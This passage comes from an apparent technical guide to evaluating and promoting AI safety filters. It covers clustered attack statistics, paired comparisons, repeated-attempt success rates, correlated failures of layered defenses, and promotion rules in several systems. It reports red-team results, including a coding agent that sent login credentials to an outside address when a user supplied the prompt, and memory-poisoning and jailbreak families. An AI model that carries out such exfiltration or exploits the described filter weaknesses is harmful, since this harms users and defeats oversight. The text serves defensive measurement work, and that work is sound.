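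The invented archive has 1,000 attacks in families of 20. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the archive provides about as much information as 95 independent attacks. At this correlation, if filter A misses one attack in a family, it has a 53% chance of missing any other given attack in that family, compared with 6% overall.

Filter A's measured miss rate is still 6%, but it is much less certain. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from 4.7% to 7.6% for 60 misses in 1,000 independent attacks. For the same miss rate on 95 attacks, it runs from about 3% to 13%.

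Writing more variants of known attacks barely increases the effective sample size. With 50 families and ρ at 0.5, it stays below 100 even with a million attacks. If the same 1,000 attacks were spread over 200 families of five, the effective size would be about 333. Collecting a new technique is therefore much more useful than having a model paraphrase an old one.

The engineers have to estimate ρ from how misses cluster in their own results, and they shouldn't assume it is small. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* grouped attacks by the harmful request behind them. The choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded on one model and 50% on another. These percentages can't be put directly into the formula, because they group attacks by request rather than technique and come from a statistical model that measures variation on a different scale. But they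 show that outcomes can be strongly linked, and that the strength of the link varies between models.

Kaur points out that the effective sample size is also only an approximation. A beta-binomial model accounts for the clustering directly by letting each family have its own miss rate. For a filter that missed none of the 1,000 attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the miss rate. Using the effective size of 95 in the exact formula gives 3.1%, and a beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives about 1.7%. These two corrected bounds differ by almost a factor of two, but both are more than five times the uncorrected one.

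### What counts as one test

Running the same attack several times creates clusters too. Kaur's example comes from the documentation for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do so. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were bad, so readers can't calculate the share of bad responses, which is closer to what users experience.

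An adaptive campaign, in which an expert bases each prompt on the last reply, counts as one trial even if it includes 100 prompts. A second trial requires starting again with another person or random seed. Treating the 100 prompts as independent tests would greatly overstate the evidence from a failed campaign.

A single failed attack campaign can be strong evidence that a system is safe if such campaigns usually succeed against unsafe systems and rarely against safe ones. Kaur gives an example with invented rates, in which a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of 9, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would when the worrying rate is 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe systems, the factor is only 1.5. The developer can estimate the success rate against unsafe systems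 by running the campaign on a system known to be weak. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such systems but almost never report the result.

### Attacks from outside the sample

A confidence interval describes only the population that the tester sampled from. Kaur illustrates this with a hypothetical filter that fails on only one kind of input, which is very rare in the test and very common in use. A test of any size could find no failures while the filter fails constantly in production. To rule this out, the tester needs a reason to think that the test inputs are like the production inputs.

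*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tests a filter that flags text with improbable word sequences. It blocked all 100 harmful requests when the attacker had added the same string of odd characters to each. By the rule of three, its miss rate on such attacks would be below about 3%. At the same threshold, it blocked none of 100 attacks written in fluent English. The similar filter that Pratap and colleagues tested failed for the same reason.

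Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports a larger gap between two tests. On a benchmark of planted instructions, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, which the employee ran in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to send login credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic explains that its defenses look for instructions the user didn't give, and here the user had supplied them. The tests differ, and the post doesn't name the model used in the exercise. But the benchmark covers only instructions hidden in content, so more runs of it would not have revealed this weakness.

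Kaur also compared two public attack collections with 9,089 real user queries. The collections' prompts scored 0.19 with each other and 0.055 with the real queries on a measure of similarity in meaning. The low similarity to real queries is a weak criticism of the collections, because the queries came from ordinary users and the attacks weren't designed to resemble ordinary queries. A comparison with real attack traffic would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of it.

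Filter A's interval of 3% to 13% applies to attacks sampled the same way as those in the archive. It does not limit the miss rate against techniques invented later.

### Comparing two filters on the same attacks

Both filters could do worse on new attacks while B2 kept its lead over A, so how they compare is partly separate from how well each would perform. Testing both on the same 1,000 attacks helps the engineers compare them.

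| | B2 catches | B2 misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 923 | 17 |
| A misses | 32 | 28 |

The 951 attacks on which the filters agree don't favor either one. The other 49 split 32 to 17 in B2's favor. If the filters were equally good, each of these 49 attacks would be equally likely to favor either filter, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.044 (the exact McNemar test). Comparing 60 misses with 45 as if each filter had faced a separate set of 1,000 attacks would give a chance of about 0.13, because attacks that are hard for both filters would add noise to the comparison.

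A p-value of 0.044 is weak evidence that B2 is better than A. The 95% interval for B2's advantage runs from about 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points, so the improvement could be tiny. The test also assumes that the 49 attacks are independent, but attacks from the same family may not be. If a single family supplied 20 of B2's 32 gains, B2 would have done worse than A on everything else, with 12 gains and 17 losses.

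One rough correction is to count families instead of attacks. Suppose B2 did better than A in nine families, worse in five and the same in the rest. If the two were equally good, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 0.42, so this result is no evidence of a general improvement. Another is to draw 50 families at random from the archive, with repeats allowed, recalculate B2's lead, and do this thousands of times. If B2 falls behind A in many of the draws, the lead depends on a few families.

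*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compared attacks on a model with and without a defense like SmoothLLM. Of 300 paired attempts, 43 succeeded only without the defense and 15 succeeded only with it (exact test, p = 0.0003). The 300 attempts were three runs on the same 100 harmful requests, so they were not independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The difference would probably still be significant after correcting for this.

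Comparing the failure rates of two systems generally takes more data than setting an upper limit on one system's rate. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to make a 1% failure rate implausible. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% would require about 3,679 prompts per system if the results were not paired. Most public test sets are large enough to set the 1% limit but too small to detect that drop.

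### Does B2 pass the utility gate?

B2 blocked 70 of 20,000 benign requests, or 0.35%, against a limit of 0.4%. The gate checks whether the true rate could be above the limit, so only the upper end of the interval matters. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the true rate at which a filter would have only a 5% chance of blocking 70 or fewer requests. For B2 this is about 0.43%, so the engineers can't rule out that it breaks the limit. Filter A, with 60 false blocks, has an upper bound of about 0.37% and passes.

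More data would narrow the gap. If B2 blocked 157 of 45,000 requests, almost the same rate as before, the upper bound would be just under 0.4%. Shadow mode is a convenient way to collect the extra requests. They should all be new, because the engineers chose B2's threshold using the first 20,000.

If B2's true rate is exactly 0.35%, a sample of 45,000 gives it only about an even chance of passing, because the count will randomly exceed 157 about half the time. For an 80% chance, the engineers would need about 95,000 requests. The sample should also come from many customers, because a thousand near-identical requests from one company are a family, just like variants of one attack.

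Requiring the upper bound to be under the limit puts the burden of proof on the candidate. If an owner instead let B2 through unless the evidence showed that it broke the limit, almost any filter would pass a very small test.

### When the attacker can try again

An attacker with k independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate of one attempt. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.1% on one attempt, for which the formula gives 9.5% after 100 attempts. The rate Anthropic reports after 100 adaptive attempts is 5% to 6%.

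The likely reason, as with Opus 4.5, is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose 10% of the targets are vulnerable, each attempt on those succeeds 1% of the time, and attacks on the rest never work. The average success rate on one attempt is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each target, the attacker has broken 63% of the vulnerable targets, or 6.3% of all targets.

The gap could also be due to rounding. Anthropic gives the rate for single attempts as "roughly 0.1%". If the true rate is anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, independent attempts would produce an overall rate between 4.9% and 13.9%, which includes the reported range. Adaptive attackers also learn from their failures, which raises the overall rate and could hide some of the variation between targets.

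The distinction matters for extrapolation. For 1,000 attempts, the independent formula predicts 63%, while the example with 10% vulnerable targets never exceeds 10%. A developer can't tell which is closer from the published figures for one and 100 attempts. The only safe approach is to test with as many attempts as the threat model allows.

Attack success rates for Opus 4.6 also rise more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. VentureBeat reports that when the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have made success practically certain by then. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so even a full curve of success rates applies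 only to the setting where it was measured.

The meaning of a percentage also depends on what it is a share of. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported a 1.4% success rate against Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards. That is the share of attacks encountered by the model that succeeded, not the share of environments the attacker eventually broke. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, the attacker would succeed within 100 attempts about 76% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, for the reasons above, but the 1.4% doesn't measure the risk from a persistent attacker.

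### Why the miss rates of layers don't multiply

Filter A misses 6% of attacks and B2 misses 4.5%, so the engineers might consider running both and blocking whatever either one flags. The table of paired results shows that the pair would miss 28 attacks in the archive. If the filters' errors were independent, the pair would miss about three (6% × 4.5% = 0.27%).

For two filters that see the same input, the exact relationship is

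joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and r is the correlation between the filters' misses. For A and B2, r is about 0.51. Multiplication is correct only when r is 0.

The second filter still helps, since it reduces missed attacks from 45 to 28, but it also adds false blocks. A blocks 60 of the 20,000 benign requests and B2 blocks 70, so together they block between 70 and 130, depending on the overlap. The measured rate stays within 0.4% only if B2 also blocks at least 50 of the benign requests that A blocks.

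*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested this on real defenses. An automated attacker tried to get 100 harmful requests past each of six defenses separately, and then past all six together. Against the separate defenses, it succeeded between 65% and 75% of the time. Multiplying the six rates predicts a 14% success rate against all six together, but this counts the model's own refusals six times. Counting only the requests that had beaten every defense separately gives a better estimate of 47.3%. The measured rate against all six together was 57.3%.

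So even an estimate that allowed for shared weaknesses was too optimistic. The attacker had used a different prompt against each defense, so the separate results couldn't show how all six would respond to the same prompt. Some of the defenses also change the prompt or the model's instructions, which alters the input to later defenses. The six together improved on the best single defense, which allowed 64.7%, but by less than half as much as estimated. The researchers also tested four pairs of defenses, and no pair was better than its stronger member alone.

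The researchers found little evidence that particular pairs of defenses shared a special weakness. Even with no defense, two runs of the attack succeeded on largely the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of defenses had a clearly higher correlation. Most of the overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered than others. Whatever its cause, the overlap equally reduces the protection a developer would gain by adding another layer.

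Two filters' results can also be highly correlated because neither filter blocks anything. On 800 attack prompts from the study, two of the defenses blocked none, so their results were identical to each other and to the results with no defense. Including the undefended model in the comparison exposes such filters.

Testing each defense separately doesn't show how many harmless prompts the combined system will refuse. With a seventh defense added, the system refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no single defense had refused. A developer has to test the assembled system both for harmful prompts it lets through and for harmless prompts it refuses.

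### Picking the winner

Suppose the engineers had tried 20 candidates, all with the same true miss rate as filter A, 6%. On 1,000 independent attacks, chance alone would give the best candidate about 46 misses, almost exactly B2's score. Because the winner was partly lucky, it will probably do worse on new attacks. In practice, the candidates would all face the same attacks and tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces this effect, but it grows when the attacks cluster in families.

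Comparing many filters also makes a falsely significant result more likely. A filter that is no better than A has about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better at the usual two-sided threshold of 0.05. With 20 such filters and independent results, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0025 for 20 candidates. Even for just B and B2, it falls to 0.025, and B2's result of 0.044 no longer passes. The correction is somewhat harsh here because B and B2 are the same filter at different thresholds, but B2's result only narrowly passed without it.

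Selecting among repeated runs makes false positives more likely. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* ran each comparison three times and combined the runs in one test, because reporting only the smallest of the three p-values would roughly triple the false positive rate. On one model, the first two runs seemed to confirm a finding about pairs of defenses, but the finding no longer held once the third was included.

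The best protection is a final test on families that played no part in the choice. But if the invented service's engineers reserve 25 of the 50 families for that test, it will be only about as informative as a test on 48 independent attacks. They could instead use the whole archive for choosing and collect new families for the final test, which takes longer but also tests B2 on unfamiliar attacks.

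Kaur recommends publishing the types of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria before the test. Readers can then see how many comparisons the developer planned and whether the reported one was among them, though this doesn't remove the bias.

### Limits that more testing can't remove

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* whether a filter could block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and assume a model that could produce any finite text. Under that assumption, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can determine in finite time whether any given text violates it.

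Some policies are undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly judge every text against them. A ban on every program that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable, while a ban on listed phrases is decidable. Someone could write a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and performs the harmful action only if the calculation finishes. A perfect filter would have to determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. Every filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks every banned text must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

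A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them extremely rarely in practice. Suppose some finite list of texts covers 99.9% of what a model produces. A filter that allows only the permitted texts on the list lets no forbidden text through and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Compiling such a list would be hopeless, but its existence shows that the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. Real models also stop at a maximum length, so they can produce only finitely many texts. A perfect filter for them therefore exists in principle, although the proof doesn't show how to build it.

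Measurement can therefore show how often a filter fails on a particular kind of traffic, which the theorem does not establish. Even a low average failure rate can leave a serious risk from attackers. At the miss rate from its replay test, B2 would miss 4.5 attacks a day on a service with a million daily requests. If each miss caused $10,000 of damage, the service would lose $45,000 a day.

The theorem also allows some rules to be enforced exactly. If the owner can list the harmful actions, and a monitor sees every action and can stop it, the monitor can prevent all the harmful ones without blocking anything else. Testing can support the claim that the list is correct and the monitor's access is complete, but can't prove it. For policies about what a text means or what effect it will have, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "the system must never output this" with a tolerated error rate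 for a stated kind of use and a stated attacker.

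## Written rules for promoting a filter

Candidate B2 catches 15 more of the recorded attacks than filter A, but at the measured rates it would wrongly block about 500 more requests a day. An engineer who has spent a month on B2 will tend to stress the extra attacks caught, while a product manager will tend to stress the blocked requests. With a promotion rule, the team decides how to weigh the two before anyone sees the results.

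### Why the rule comes before the results

There are many reasonable ways to compare two filters, and some of them will usually favor the candidate. The F1 score, for example, depends on the mix of attacks and benign requests in the test:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught ÷ (2 × attacks caught + attacks missed + false blocks)

The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the invented service's three filters. The second row shows the scores if the engineers had tested only 1,000 benign requests and found the same false-block rates.

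| Test set | Filter A | Candidate B | Candidate B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attacks, 20,000 benign requests | 94.0 | 93.2 | 94.3 |
| 1,000 attacks, 1,000 benign requests | 96.8 | 97.7 | 97.5 |

Candidate B ranks last in one row and first in the other, although its error rates are the same in both. Anyone allowed to choose the test set after seeing both rows could argue for or against B. Neither row shows that B also exceeds the service's limit on false blocks.

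*JANUS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) set its thresholds before searching for a better defense. Its system protects web applications against data that makes them run an attacker's code. The system's attack archive and promotion rule are much like those an AI safety filter needs, though it isn't one itself.

A promotion rule can contain a mistake. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) studies a safety layer made of instructions, text patterns and an output filter, which a language model tries to improve one change at a time. The researchers' rule rejected one change after a platform error lost a result from the newer version's test. Both versions had produced one unsafe output, but the lost result made the unsafe share appear to rise from 1 in 90 to 1 in 89. The researchers changed the rule to compare only prompts that both versions had completed, applied it again, and kept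 a record of both decisions. The amendment was fair because it would help or hurt any candidate equally, unlike lowering a threshold because a favorite had narrowly missed it.

### The parts of a rule

A promotion rule for a filter needs at least five parts:

- a minimum performance on new attacks, such as the threat that prompted the update or families absent from the training data
- a limit on how much worse the candidate may do on old attacks that the incumbent already stops
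- a utility gate
- a limit on added delay, usually for the slowest 5% of requests, because a good average can hide them
- instructions for what happens when a candidate fails

The rule also has to cover tests that give no clear answer. Yang and colleagues treat an inconclusive replay as a failure. They include an attack only if it works when the defense is off, because otherwise a broken attack would look like a successful block.

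For agents, the utility gate should cover legitimate tasks during an attack as well as ordinary ones. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that a language model rewrites after each batch of failures, with no acceptance test before a rewrite takes effect. The researchers tested four models as the rewriter against attacks that plant malicious entries in an agent's memory. With GPT-5.5, attack success fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, and the agent completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks, up from 88.1%. But when its memory contained a planted entry, the agent completed only 7.2% of its users' legitimate tasks, down from 57.8%. A gate that measured only ordinary tasks would have passed this defense, even though an attacker could use it to stop the agent from doing most of its legitimate work. With the other three models, the agent completed 74% to 86% of legitimate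 tasks under attack, so the loss was avoidable.

### One round of Sangfor's system

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a written rule to update its production filter since April 2026. The filter is a small language model that labels each conversation harmful or harmless. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes the updating system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which works in rounds.

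A round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the filter is letting through a new jailbreak technique or a harmful topic it never learned. They hear of techniques from customers, their own tests, research papers and security forums. To find new topics, SESG also looks for live conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, groups similar ones, and sends any group of 30 or more to the staff. The staff then write a description of the threat and attach at least 30 examples.

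Language models use this description to generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new technique, the models rewrite both harmful and harmless requests in the new style, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the style itself. For a new topic, every harmless example is close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. A request for betting advice might have a harmless counterpart about discouraging gambling.

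SESG next checks that each label matches the staff's description and that the batch covers the threat evenly. It runs the deployed filter eight times on each remaining example and keeps every one that the filter ever misclassified or gave an uncertain result for, along with some of the easy ones. Between 50% and 70% of the batch remains.

SESG then trains a new filter from the original base model, using the examples kept from this round and all earlier ones. Because the new filter doesn't build on the deployed one, Sangfor can discard a bad round without carrying anything over.

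Finally, SESG tests the new filter and applies the promotion rule:

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down more than 5 points from the deployed version | Deploy |
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new training data |
| Anything else | Repair the filter with further training, then test again |

The repair stage uses reinforcement learning that rewards correct decisions and penalizes missed attacks more than false blocks. If the repaired filter still fails, the round goes back to data generation. After a second failed attempt, the threat goes to a person.

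Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of the 15 new threats Sangfor faced. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. A round took about 16 hours, or 24 with a repair, and needed about two hours of staff time. Updating the filter by hand had taken 40 to 90 hours per threat.

"Closed" means that the filter passed Sangfor's rule on test sets drawn mostly from Sangfor's own traffic. The paper compares its reported scores with the deployment threshold, so the company apparently used the same sets to make decisions and report results. Sangfor also reproduced three published attacks that the system had not trained on, which is a better check. The test sets for these attacks contain no harmless requests that the filter could wrongly block, so the share of attacks caught is F1 ÷ (2 − F1), with F1 as a fraction.

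| Published attack | Caught by the original filter | Caught after six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| CC-BOS (classical Chinese) | 59.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepInception (role-play) | 69.8% | 94.3% |
| LogicBreak (logical notation) | 55.6% | 85.8% |

The gains are large and show that the filter learned more than the wording of Sangfor's examples. But despite LogicBreak's final F1 score of 92.4, one attack in seven still gets through, and none of these attacks was adaptive.

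### What an F1 score of 95 allows

Filters with very different errors can pass the first half of Sangfor's rule.

| Test set | Attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks, 100 harmless requests | 98% | 8% | 95.1 |
| 100 attacks, 100 harmless requests | 90.5% | 0% | 95.0 |
| 1,260 attacks, 643 harmless requests | 98% | 16% | 95.1 |

The first filter blocks one harmless request in twelve, and the second misses almost one attack in ten. The third row uses the proportions of Sangfor's role-play test set, where attacks outnumber harmless requests about two to one. False blocks therefore count for less, so a filter can make twice as many and still pass. On this set, Sangfor's original filter blocked 67% of the harmless requests but scored 84.

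The filters that Sangfor deployed did much better than the rule required. After the gambling round, the filter caught 98.9% of attacks on that topic and blocked 1.5% of the harmless requests. After the role-play round, the figures were 97.7% and 1.7%. In an experiment with a different mix of training data, a filter that blocked 8.0% of harmless gambling-related requests had an F1 score of 94.0. That was one point too low for production, so under the rule it would have gone for repair.

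The harmless requests in these test sets are deliberately difficult, and the rule sets no condition for ordinary traffic. Sangfor tracks six general safety benchmarks, but a poor score on them doesn't stop a deployment. The score on one of them, OpenAIM, fell from 77.8 to 73.8 in the fourth round and recovered to 77.0 in the fifth. A developer could avoid both problems by replacing F1 with a maximum miss rate and a maximum false-block rate, and by measuring the false-block rate on ordinary requests as well as difficult ones.

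### Small losses can add up

The second half of the rule allows the filter's F1 score on each earlier threat to fall by up to 5 points per round. For a filter with no false blocks, a fall from 99 to 94 raises the share of attacks it misses from 2.0% to 11.3%.

SESG compares each new filter only with the previous one, so the losses could also accumulate. Over five rounds, the score on an old threat could fall from 99 to 74 without any round breaking the rule. A filter with that score and no false blocks would catch only 59% of attacks.

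Medical regulators call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated rules for approving a long series of software updates. Performance regularly crept down under simple rules that didn't control their error rates. Rules that limited errors over the whole series slowed the decline and still approved most of the useful updates. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same throughout. A filter's owner can't assume this, because attackers change their methods. A simpler protection is to also compare each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the best score any deployed version has achieved on each threat.

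Sangfor's published results show no such decline. The score for classical Chinese, the first threat the system learned, was 96.7 in the first round, 95.2 in the fourth and 96.2 in the sixth. The score for a learned threat never fell by more than 0.9 points between one deployed version and the next. The rule would have allowed much larger losses, so the scores probably stayed steady because SESG retrains on all the earlier examples every time.

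The fifth round, on role-play, came closest to testing this. Before repair, the new filter had lost between 1.5 and 2.0 points on each of the four earlier threats. The rule allows that, and SESG repaired the filter only because it scored 93.5 on role-play. If it had scored 95, Sangfor would have deployed it with those losses. The repair recovered most or all of them. An allowance of 1 point would have stopped the unrepaired filter and passed every version that Sangfor deployed.

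A 1-point limit is tight enough to require large test sets. Sangfor's set for dangerous safety advice has only 128 harmful and 56 harmless examples, so each extra miss lowers the F1 score by about 0.4 points, and three chance misses would exceed the limit.

The repair also lowered SESG's score on attacks written in mathematical notation, which it had not yet learned to recognize. Retraining on role-play had happened to raise that score from 66.6 to 73.2, and the repair reduced it to 68.7. The promotion rule covers only the new threat and earlier ones, so this drop couldn't affect the decision. The drop came from a single run and may be chance, and the next round raised the score to 97.0. But a filter can get better at every known threat while getting worse at the next one, and a promotion rule can detect this only if it includes a test on attack families withheld from training.

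### Three other rules

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses RuleForge internally to write patterns that flag web requests exploiting newly published software flaws. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes five checks that each pattern must pass. The table compares RuleForge's promotion rule with the others.

| | SESG | Enmo | JANUS | RuleForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A trained safety filter | Instructions, text patterns and an output filter | Settings of the web server, application and operating system | Patterns that flag web requests |
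| Attacks | F1 of at least 95 on the new threat; at most 5 points lost on any earlier one | No rise in unsafe outputs | Every archived attack blocked | At least 8 of 10 test requests classified correctly; a model judge scores sensitivity at 0.5 or more |
| Legitimate use | Only as part of F1 | No rise in refusals of harmless prompts | All 12 training workflows still work | The judge scores specificity at 0.7 or more; over 70% of matching internet addresses are known to be malicious |
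| Delay | No limit | No limit | At most 10% more for the slowest requests | No limit |
| Final approval | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | A security engineer |

Enmo also requires at least one of its two measures to improve. The rule as summarized in the paper allows no rise in refusals, but the full version seems to allow a rise of up to 2 percentage points. This difference had no effect in the first experiments, because the test had about 30 harmless prompts and a single extra refusal raised the rate by 3.3 points.

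In those experiments, the improving model made eleven distinct proposals. Checks on length and wording stopped five before testing, and the rule rejected four more, including two that would have increased unsafe outputs. It accepted the remaining two. But the researchers had applied the rule only to Claude Haiku 4.5. When they put the same safety layer around GPT-5.3-Codex, harmful requests succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% under the original handwritten layer and 1.3% with no layer. These differences could be chance at that sample size, but they led the researchers to require later changes to pass on both models.

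JANUS has the strictest rule for old attacks. Yang and colleagues applied JANUS to 16 vulnerable installations of web software and then tried four new attacks on each. The new attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% to 55.0% against five existing defenses, and the installations passed 98.4% of their functionality tests. Three automated attackers that had played no part in building the defenses then attacked every installation. They broke through in 5 of 48 cases, and in 10 of 48 when they could read the defense's settings.

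RuleForge's first check is weak by itself. A language model writes seven malicious and three harmless requests for each pattern, and the pattern passes if it gets no more than two wrong, so it could pass while flagging two of the three harmless requests. The later checks exist partly to catch such patterns. In an experiment on 50 software flaws, adding the model judge and feeding its criticisms back into the next attempt cut the number of bad patterns by 67% without losing any good ones. But the judge is far from reliable. Its AUROC was 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, and it missed problems in three of the nine patterns on which the researchers compared its reasoning with an expert's. The check against real traffic is also limited to patterns that don't examine the body of a request.

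### Should a candidate be allowed to lose anything?

The results from JANUS offer some support for a strict rule. For 14 of the 16 installations, the system found settings that blocked every archived attack and met the other conditions. Those settings let through 1 of 56 new attacks. For the other two installations, the system ran out of time, and the last acceptable settings let through 3 of 8. However, those two installations may have been harder to protect. In one of them, the attack's file write overlapped with something the application needed to do, so the system could not find settings that stopped the attack and kept the application working.

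Strict rules suit JANUS because an exploit either achieves its effect or doesn't, and its controls behave the same way every time. Test results for a safety filter are noisier. Khan and colleagues rejected one redesign because unsafe outputs on Claude Haiku 4.5 had risen from two to three in a small test. On 290 previously unused prompts, the redesign was as safe as the accepted version on Haiku and safer on GPT-5.3-Codex, where its unsafe rate was 0.0%, compared with 1.9% for the accepted version. This was one run and the difference could be luck, so the researchers kept to their decision. But a rule that forbids any rise in unsafe outputs will often reject good candidates when one output can decide the result.

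Rejecting good updates does harm when threats keep changing. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) tested promotion rules for software that detects network intrusions. On 13 recordings of network traffic played in order, installing every update always did at least as well as never updating. On five recordings, a cautious rule accepted at most one update per recording and kept no more than 9% of the improvement that came from installing them all. On two others it kept 91% and 129%, but needed more than 1,200 labelled examples for each. Harmful updates appeared only in tests designed to produce them. An owner whose updates are usually good and easy to undo can therefore lose more from a strict rule than from a loose one.

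Another option is to let gains offset losses. *GUARD* (2026), a system for improving AI agents, accepts a change if its net gain exceeds a penalty for the tasks it makes worse, after ignoring small differences that could be noise. This makes sense for ordinary tasks, where the user cares about overall performance, but it is riskier for a safety filter because attackers choose which technique to use. If a new filter blocks ten more techniques but misses one that the old filter blocked, the attackers can all switch to that one.

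On the other hand, attacks that only the candidate catches get past the incumbent today, and people may already be using them. Attacks that only the incumbent catches will do no harm until someone tries them again after the candidate replaces it. A sensible compromise is to reject a candidate if it misses any attack that the incumbent catches and that could do serious damage, but to tolerate a few other losses if the candidate catches more attacks overall.

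### Who approves the change?

Automatic approval is fast, which matters when attackers are already using a new technique. Sangfor's staff confirm each threat at the start and take over when SESG fails twice, but the system handles everything in between. The company keeps the first step manual because an attacker might otherwise feed the system misleading examples that train the filter to allow something harmful. The paper mentions a release review but doesn't describe it.

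People can notice problems that a test score doesn't show. One instruction accepted under Enmo's rule began "For benchmark tool-use tasks" because the improving model had seen only failures from benchmarks. A later accepted change told the protected model not to refuse automation requests over concerns about spam or copyright. It caused no measured harm, but Khan and colleagues say they would not release it without human review, because it could make the model comply with a spam request that the text patterns had missed.

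Human review is slow and can become a bottleneck. Garg and colleagues limited the number of software flaws that RuleForge processed to avoid overwhelming the engineers who check its patterns. Running automatic tests first to remove the worst candidates makes better use of reviewers' time.

Reviewers can also override a rule. Khan and colleagues adopted their latest version, v22, without running their own test on it, because it fixed a flaw in the previous version. That version told the model that no danger had been detected whenever the text patterns found nothing, which helped attackers who disguised their requests. On disguised requests, rewording this instruction cut harmful task completion from 16% to 0% on one model and from 28% to 8% on another. But the rewording also increased refusals of harmless tool tasks on all four models tested, which the rule forbids. The researchers disclose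 this and can restore the previous version with one command.

A rule should allow such exceptions without making them routine. It could let a reviewer reject a candidate that passes, but require a named person to give written reasons for accepting one that fails.

### A rule for candidate B2

The three stricter ways of treating regressions lead to different decisions on B2. A rule that requires every archived attack to be blocked would reject B2, but it would also reject filter A. A rule that forbids any rise in false blocks would reject B2 because it blocked 70 benign requests and A blocked 60, a difference that could easily be chance. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the same rule would accept B2, but it would also accept a filter that wrongly blocked 2.3% of requests, or about 23,000 a day. The tolerance therefore has to suit the size of the service as well as the size of the test.

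The invented service's owner could instead write a rule with two stages. Shadow mode blocks nobody, so it can require less evidence than enforcement.

| Part of the rule | To enter shadow mode | To enforce decisions | B2's result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks | No condition | Misses no more than A on attacks from at least 25 new families | Not tested |
| Recorded attacks | Misses no more than A in total | Also lets through no severe attack that A blocks | 45 misses against 60; 17 lost attacks still to classify |
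| False blocks | Measured rate of at most 0.4% | 95% upper bound of at most 0.4% on new requests | Measured 0.35%; upper bound 0.43% |
| Delay | 95% of decisions within 100 milliseconds | The same on live traffic | 80 milliseconds in testing (an assumed figure) |

B2 can enter shadow mode but can't replace A yet. It still has to be tested on the extra benign requests and the new attack families. The owner should define "severe" before the engineers read the 17 attacks that A blocks and B2 misses. Otherwise, it would be tempting to decide that none of them is severe.

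If one of them is severe, the engineers will have to retrain B2 or change its threshold. Either change produces a new candidate, which must start from the first stage. The owner should also limit the number of attempts, since each one is another chance to pass by luck. After two failures, the owner could require the engineers to explain what went wrong before they propose another candidate. Filter A stays in production until a candidate meets every condition for enforcement.

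## Shadow mode, limited enforcement and rollback

Candidate B2 has met the invented service's conditions for shadow mode, during which filter A still makes the decisions users see. Pal and colleagues describe how Uber moves an update to its filter, Persona Guardrail, from shadow mode to full use.

### How Uber moves an update into production

An update usually changes the policy's lists of permitted and forbidden purposes and leaves the language model that reads them alone. It goes through these steps:

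1. The engineers clone the lists in use and edit only the clone.
2. They divide recorded examples into a discovery pool, for finding errors and proposing changes, and held-out pools, for testing the result. Near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign all go into the same pool.
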